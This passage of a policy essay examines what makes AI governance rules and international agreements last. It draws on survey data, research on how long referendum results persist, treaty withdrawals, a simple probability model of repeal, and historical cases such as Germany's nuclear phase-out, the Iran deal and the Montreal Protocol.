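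Support also looks weaker when people have to choose between kinds of rules. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025. They showed each person pairs of invented proposals that differed in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. They measured how much each feature mattered by comparing how often people chose proposals with it.

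People chose proposals that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than those that put innovation first. The preference for international over national rules was about a quarter as large, though greater for military AI, and came from respondents in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and Britain. Americans had no clear preference, and Chinese respondents preferred national rules. Public demand for international rules was therefore weakest in the two countries whose agreement matters most for advanced AI. People there would not necessarily oppose an agreement, because even the less popular options scored above the middle of the rating scale across the whole sample.

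A survey by the research organisation RAND gives some idea of why. For *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026) asked 2,000 American adults in spring 2025 whom they would trust most to manage and operate very capable AI. The most common answer was "none of the above", even though 78% had rated the importance of oversight at 6 or more out of 10. Those who chose an arrangement most often chose partnerships between countries or between government and business. But the question was about running AI systems, and someone who doesn't want an international body to run them could still want one to inspect systems run by others.

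People who worried more about China leading in AI were more likely to prefer the US government. In the researchers' statistical model, each extra point of worry on the ten-point scale multiplied the odds of choosing the US government over "none of the above" by about 1.14. Over five points that becomes:

1.14⁵ ≈ 1.9

Someone at 10 on the scale would thus have nearly twice the odds of someone at 5, if they were alike in everything else the model included. Worry about China had no detectable effect on support for a multinational partnership. Sargent and colleagues nevertheless think that tension between the US and China may have to ease before Americans accept oversight by foreign or international institutions. Americans' opinion of China has improved recently, which may help a little.

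## What older laws and treaties show about durability

AI laws and pledges are at most a few years old, so it is too early to know how many will last. Some of the best evidence on how long older policies last comes from American states, where voters have been deciding policies in referendums for more than a century.

### Referendums decided by a few votes

Zach Freitas-Groff, an economist at Stanford University, studied more than 800 state policies that voters had narrowly approved or rejected since 1900, by margins within about 2.5 percentage points of the threshold for passing. If he had compared all approved policies with all rejected ones, the approved ones could have been in force more often decades later simply because they were more popular to begin with.

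A proposal that gets 50.5% of the vote has almost the same support as one that gets 49.5%. Bad weather or another contest on the same ballot could have reversed either result. Narrow winners and narrow losers should therefore be alike in everything except the outcome, so a large difference between them decades later is probably due to the vote. Economists call this kind of comparison a regression discontinuity design.

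According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Persistence in policy* (2023), passing a referendum raised a policy's chance of being in effect 20, 40 or 100 years later by over 40 percentage points. After a century, a little under 80% of the policies that narrowly passed were in effect. A little under 40% of those that narrowly failed were also in effect, because many passed at a later attempt, mostly within the first few decades.

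Freitas-Groff's explanation is that campaigners and politicians stop paying attention to an issue after the vote, so whatever the voters decided stays in place. He found no evidence that people came to like a policy because it was in force. Downs thought that fading attention left problems unsolved, but it can also protect a solution that has already become law.

AI rules may get less of this protection. Policies that received more news coverage before the vote, or affected more people, persisted less, and AI gets a lot of coverage. The effect also seems weaker for taxes and acts of Congress, where a defeated proposal often passes later in a milder form. Freitas-Groff mentions research that found that executive orders are repealed even less often than laws. Biden's AI order was revoked quickly, but most executive orders are routine, and Republicans had promised in their 2024 platform to repeal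 that one.

### Reforms that gain defenders

The political scientist Eric Patashnik puts less weight on inattention. In *Reforms at Risk*, he argues that reforms last when they break up the institutions and alliances behind the old policy and give new groups a reason to defend the new one.

When Congress deregulated the airlines in 1978, it also arranged to abolish the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had protected them from competition. Kelman (2008), in *How to sustain reforms*, a column about Patashnik's book, adds that deregulation bankrupted the airlines that had gained most from the old rules. New airlines appeared, and companies invested in routes that made sense only in an open market. Within a few years, restoring regulation would have hurt many businesses, and the agency most likely to argue for it no longer existed.

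The Tax Reform Act of 1986 removed dozens of tax breaks and used the money to lower tax rates. Politicians from both parties applauded as Ronald Reagan signed it. But over the next twenty years, as Patashnik describes, Congress created new breaks for capital gains, education savings and the energy industry. It had not changed its procedures for passing tax bills, so lobbyists could return to the same committees with the same requests. Ordinary taxpayers had each gained too little from the reform to organise against the lobbyists.

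Patashnik and Freitas-Groff disagree partly because they measure different things. Congress never repealed the 1986 act as a whole, and much of its text remained law, so it might count as a success in a study that measures whether some version of a policy remains in place. Patashnik asks whether a reform's principles still guide later decisions, and by that standard the act largely failed.

Patashnik and Zelizer, in *The Struggle to Remake Politics*, describe two other weaknesses in new laws. The first is passage by a narrow or partisan vote, which leaves angry opponents with a reason to keep fighting. They cite research showing that Congress is more likely to amend a law if many members voted against it. This is compatible with the referendum study, which compares narrow wins with narrow losses, not landslides.

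Laws passed by large majorities can also be short-lived. In 1988 Congress voted overwhelmingly to add prescription drug coverage to Medicare, the health programme for older Americans, and to charge richer pensioners up to $800 extra for it. Opponents falsely claimed that every pensioner would pay the full $800. Support collapsed, even among the poorer pensioners who stood to gain most, and Congress repealed the law about a year later.

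The other weakness is a long wait for benefits. Americans began paying the Social Security payroll tax in 1937, but monthly pensions were not due until 1942. The programme was losing popularity to a rival scheme that paid out immediately, so Congress brought the first pensions forward to 1940 and made them more generous. The EU has instead postponed the high-risk rules in its AI Act. Companies have already spent money preparing for those rules, while people whose job applications are sorted by algorithms have not yet received any protection they might fight to keep.

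AI rules could still gain supporters. A developer that has paid for safety testing may want its competitors to pay too, and auditors whose income depends on a rule will lobby to keep it. These groups also have a reason to defend a rule that is no longer useful.

### When countries leave

International organisations depend on governments that can leave. In *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?*, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2026) counted 488 exits from 534 organisations since 1914. About a fifth were suspensions. Governments chose to leave 387 times between 1914 and 2022, or three to four times a year worldwide, and the rate has not been rising.

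By one calculation, governments carry out only about 10% of their threats to leave international organizations, because the threat is often a way to bargain. In 2018 the Trump administration announced that the United States would leave the Universal Postal Union, which sets the terms for international mail. It negotiated better rates and withdrew the announcement before the waiting period ended. About half of the countries that do leave an organization eventually return. The United States left UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, under Reagan and again under Trump, and came back both times. It is due to leave for a third time on December 31, 2026.

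Countries are most likely to leave an international organisation when their preferences have moved away from the other members' or when they are losing power relative to them. A declining country has more to gain by bargaining now than by waiting. Nationalist and populist governments are not consistently more likely to leave, and organisations with strong enforcement don't lose members more often than those with weak enforcement. An AI agreement might therefore be both strict and lasting. But governments may accept strict enforcement only in organisations they already expect to like, so the finding doesn't show that adding enforcement to any agreement is harmless.

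One departure usually doesn't lead to others, unless the country leaving is powerful. Britain left the UN's industrial development agency in 2012, and eight more countries followed within five years. *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?* (2024) questions whether withdrawals generally destroy an organisation, although losing founding members does raise the risk. An AI organisation founded by the United States and China would be unusually vulnerable to either one leaving, since each would be a powerful founding member.

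These figures probably make international promises look more durable than they are. They cover only organisations with a treaty, a secretariat and regular meetings, which excludes the AI summits because they have no founding treaty. A country can also remain a member while ignoring its duties. The United States has stayed in the World Trade Organization but has blocked the appointment of judges to its appeals body, so the organisation can't fully enforce its rules.

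### Germany, Iran and the ozone layer

In 2010 Germany decided to keep its nuclear plants open longer, then reversed that decision within months. A government of Social Democrats and Greens had set a timetable in 2002 for closing the plants. Angela Merkel called it "absurd" to close safe ones, and on October 28, 2010, her coalition extended the plants' lives by an average of 12 years. Only the governing parties supported the extension, and the government tried to avoid a vote in the Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the German states, according to Der Spiegel's *A Green Light for Atomic Power* (2010).

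The Fukushima accident in Japan began on March 11, 2011. Merkel suspended the extension three days later, according to DW. She was also about to face an important state election in Baden-Württemberg, which her party had governed for 58 years. It lost power there to the Greens on March 27 (Clean Energy Wire, 2021). On June 30 the Bundestag, the lower house, voted 513 to 79 to close every plant by 2022. The German Environment Agency notes that the Left party voted against the bill because it wanted a faster closure. The Bundesrat then approved the bill, according to *German parliament backs nuclear exit by 2022* (2011).

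Public opinion in West Germany had already turned against nuclear power after Chernobyl in 1986, so the "radical sea change in public opinion" that Deutschlandmuseum's *The end of nuclear power* describes after Fukushima may have been mostly a change in intensity. Fukushima made the existing opposition urgent just before an election. Germany's phase-out law lasted because parties that had fought over nuclear power for decades had voted for it, and because a plant being dismantled can't easily restart. Even the energy crisis that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine delayed the last closures by only three and a half months, to April 2023.

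The Iran nuclear deal had much weaker support in the United States, the country that ended it. In July 2015 Iran agreed with the United States and five other powers to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. Americans were divided by party over the deal, and support in polls depended heavily on whether pollsters explained the terms. Most members of both chambers of Congress opposed it, but President Obama had not made it a treaty, which two-thirds of the Senate would have had to approve, and Senate Democrats blocked a vote to reject it.

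Obama joined the Iran nuclear deal without needing a majority in Congress, so Trump could leave it without one. He withdrew in May 2018, although international inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the deal's limits. Public opinion had not shifted greatly since Obama's decision, but the presidency had changed hands. Iran began to exceed the limits in 2019.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, a treaty to protect the ozone layer, has been far more durable. Many Americans had given up aerosol sprays in the 1970s after scientists warned that the chemicals in them, called CFCs, could destroy ozone. Public concern revived when researchers reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. That concern later faded, but governments kept carrying out the treaty, and every member of the United Nations has joined it.

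At first the treaty required countries only to halve their use of the main CFCs. Governments agreed in 1990 to eliminate them, and in 1992 they brought the date forward. They could do this quickly because the treaty lets two-thirds of the members, including majorities of both richer and developing countries, change the schedule for chemicals it already covers. The new schedule then binds every member without another ratification. Members also restricted trade in these chemicals with countries outside the treaty and paid for poorer countries to switch to substitutes. Chemical companies found they could sell the substitutes.

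### How many people have to agree

The contrast between Germany and Iran suggests that the number of consents needed to undo a commitment is important. A simple model shows how important. Suppose that in any given year there is a probability *p* that the body with power to repeal a rule is willing to do so, and that each year is independent of the others. The chance that the rule lasts *n* years is:

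(1 − *p*)ⁿ

If one body can repeal a rule and is willing to do so in 20% of years, the rule has about an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰) of lasting ten years. If repeal requires two independent bodies, each willing in 20% of years, both will be willing in 4% of years (0.2 × 0.2), and the chance rises to about 66% (0.96¹⁰).

Independence is a strong assumption. When one party controls both bodies, they tend to want the same things at the same time. If *r* is the correlation between their willingness to repeal, the chance that both are willing in a given year is:

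*p*² + *r* × *p*(1 − *p*)

| Consent needed for repeal | Chance of repeal in a year | Chance of lasting ten years |
|---|---|---|
| **One body** | 20% | 11% |
| **Two bodies, independent** | 4% | 66% |
| **Two bodies, correlation of 0.5** | 12% | 28% |
| **Two bodies that always agree** | 20% | 11% |
| **Three bodies, independent** | 0.8% | 92% |

Requiring a second body to approve a repeal doesn't make a law harder to repeal if that body always agrees with the first. In the United States, repealing a law normally requires the approval of the House, the Senate and the president, but one party sometimes controls all three. The minority can then still block a repeal, because the Senate customarily requires 60 votes to end debate. Budget bills are an exception and need only a simple majority, which is why Republicans tried to put their moratorium on state AI laws into one.

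The risk of cancellation is also not independent from year to year. A president who dislikes a rule will probably dislike it for the whole four-year term, so the risk is concentrated around inaugurations. If each president has a 20% chance of being hostile to a rule, and a decade includes three presidencies, a rule that one president can cancel has a 51% chance of surviving the decade (0.8³).

A 20% yearly risk is also much higher than most laws face. Patashnik and Zelizer cite a study of American spending programmes which found that each had about a 1% chance of ending in each of its first ten years. At that rate, about 90% would survive the decade. The risk was higher when the party balance in Congress differed from what it had been when the programme was created. The 20% figure better suits a rule that one party has promised to abolish.

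### Exits, reviews and inspections

Leaving a treaty may require fewer approvals than joining it. Two-thirds of the US Senate must approve a treaty, but presidents have withdrawn from treaties on their own, as George W. Bush did with a treaty limiting missile defences. In 2023 Congress barred presidents from leaving NATO without a two-thirds Senate vote or a new law. It could pass a similar law for an AI treaty.

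An exit clause can help an agreement last, even though it seems to make leaving easier. Governments join more readily if they know they can leave, especially when other members might outvote them. Most international organisations require six months to a year of notice, which gives members time to bargain, as they did over the postal union. The Iran deal had no notice period, so the other parties had no guaranteed time to bargain with Trump before he withdrew.

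If nobody acts, a law that requires a review after five years stays in force, but a law that expires after five years ends. Freitas-Groff's findings suggest that people will often fail to act, so whether a law continues or ends by default may matter more than the quality of the review. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas recommend regular reviews by all members, so that a dissatisfied government can seek changes before it threatens to leave.

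Inspection reassures each side that the other is not cheating secretly, but it can't stop a government from leaving openly, as the Iran deal showed. Inspection may also be hard to obtain for AI. Chatham House, a British research institute, argues that China cannot accept outside access to its developers' model weights and training processes. Inspectors might instead count chips or measure how much electricity data centres use, which would reveal less about the models but may be easier for governments to accept.

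### Durable mistakes

The main objection to durable AI rules is that some of them will be wrong. Freitas-Groff's evidence makes this worry serious, because the policies in his study persisted for reasons unrelated to what voters currently wanted. Inattention keeps bad laws in place as well as good ones, and AI changes much faster than most things governments regulate.

Take a rule that applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, the threshold in Biden's order. Suppose better methods halve the computing needed for a given level of ability every year. After five years, a developer could match the original models with:

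10²⁶ ÷ 2⁵ ≈ 3 × 10²⁴ operations

If the threshold stayed the same, the rule would not cover these models, but it might burden a developer that used a lot of computing power for something harmless.

One reply is that a law can fix the aim and leave the means open to revision. For example, it could require developers to show that a model won't help amateurs make biological weapons, and let an agency decide every year which models to test and how. The Montreal Protocol worked roughly like this. It lasted even though some of the chemicals that replaced CFCs, called HFCs, turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases. Members agreed in 2016 to cut HFCs too, through a formal amendment that each country had to ratify, without negotiating a new treaty.

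The reply works better for ozone than it might for AI. Governments could measure CFCs and agreed that they wanted to reduce them. They don't agree on how much risk from AI is acceptable, so a dispute about how to regulate it can quickly become a dispute about what the rules should achieve. Anyone who can update a rule can also weaken it, as Anthropic did when it revised its own safety framework. A law could reduce this danger by letting an agency tighten a threshold on its own but requiring a legislative vote to loosen it. The drawback is that overly cautious rules would be harder to correct if the technology proves safer than expected.

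### Does lasting governance need a crisis?

Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argue in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a Chatham House paper, that durable systems of governance "rarely emerge through foresight alone", and that a substantive one for AI may come only after a crisis. While the United States and China compete, neither wants to accept limits. A disaster could make inaction worse than cooperation and let leaders overcome opponents who would normally block them.

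The best example in Chatham House's chapter on past crises is the financial crisis of 2007–08, after which governments made banks hold more capital and created the Financial Stability Board to watch for dangers to the financial system. The chapter also examines the COVID-19 pandemic, which killed millions of people but led to few lasting international arrangements. It concludes that reform after a crisis is most likely to succeed when the harm falls on all major powers alike, its cause is clear, and suitable institutions already exist.

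These conditions are sensible, but the paper draws them from three detailed cases chosen for their variety. A broader study gives less reason to expect disasters to lead to better policy. In *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change*, Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues (2021) studied 85 countries over eight years and found that those with more frequent or more severe natural disasters were generally no more likely to improve their policies for reducing disaster risk.

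Nohrstedt and colleagues studied national policies and familiar disasters such as floods and earthquakes, so an unprecedented AI accident might have a different effect. Their finding that disasters are not usually *sufficient* for better policy is also consistent with the main claim by Wilkinson and colleagues that a crisis may be *necessary* for strong global rules on AI.

The Montreal Protocol is a better test of whether strong rules require a crisis. The ozone hole was alarming, but in 1987 scientists had not yet established its cause, and governments acted largely on forecasts of harm. They had some advantages that AI negotiators lack, including a small number of producers, who could sell substitutes. Strong rules can evidently come before a disaster when the main companies expect to adapt to them easily.

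The German case gives the crisis argument more support, since Fukushima changed the country's nuclear policy within days. But the Chernobyl disaster, which was much closer, had not persuaded the West German government to give up nuclear power. By 2011 Germany had a strong Green party and an earlier phase-out plan to return to. The accident gave politicians a reason to act on a policy that others had spent decades preparing.

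A rule made in response to a crisis can also become harder to defend once the crisis has passed. Patashnik and Zelizer warned in 2013 that once the economy recovered, opponents of the Dodd-Frank Act, the main American banking law passed after the financial crisis, could argue that it was no longer needed. In 2018 Congress exempted many medium-sized banks from the Act's strictest requirements. If an AI disaster led to emergency rules, developers could make the same argument after a few years without another one, even though the rules might be what had prevented it.

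Chatham House recommends drafting agreements and strengthening technical institutes before a crisis. Much of this work would be useful even if no crisis came. For instance, once governments agreed on how to test a model, they could start with a modest treaty and tighten it later, as they did with CFCs.
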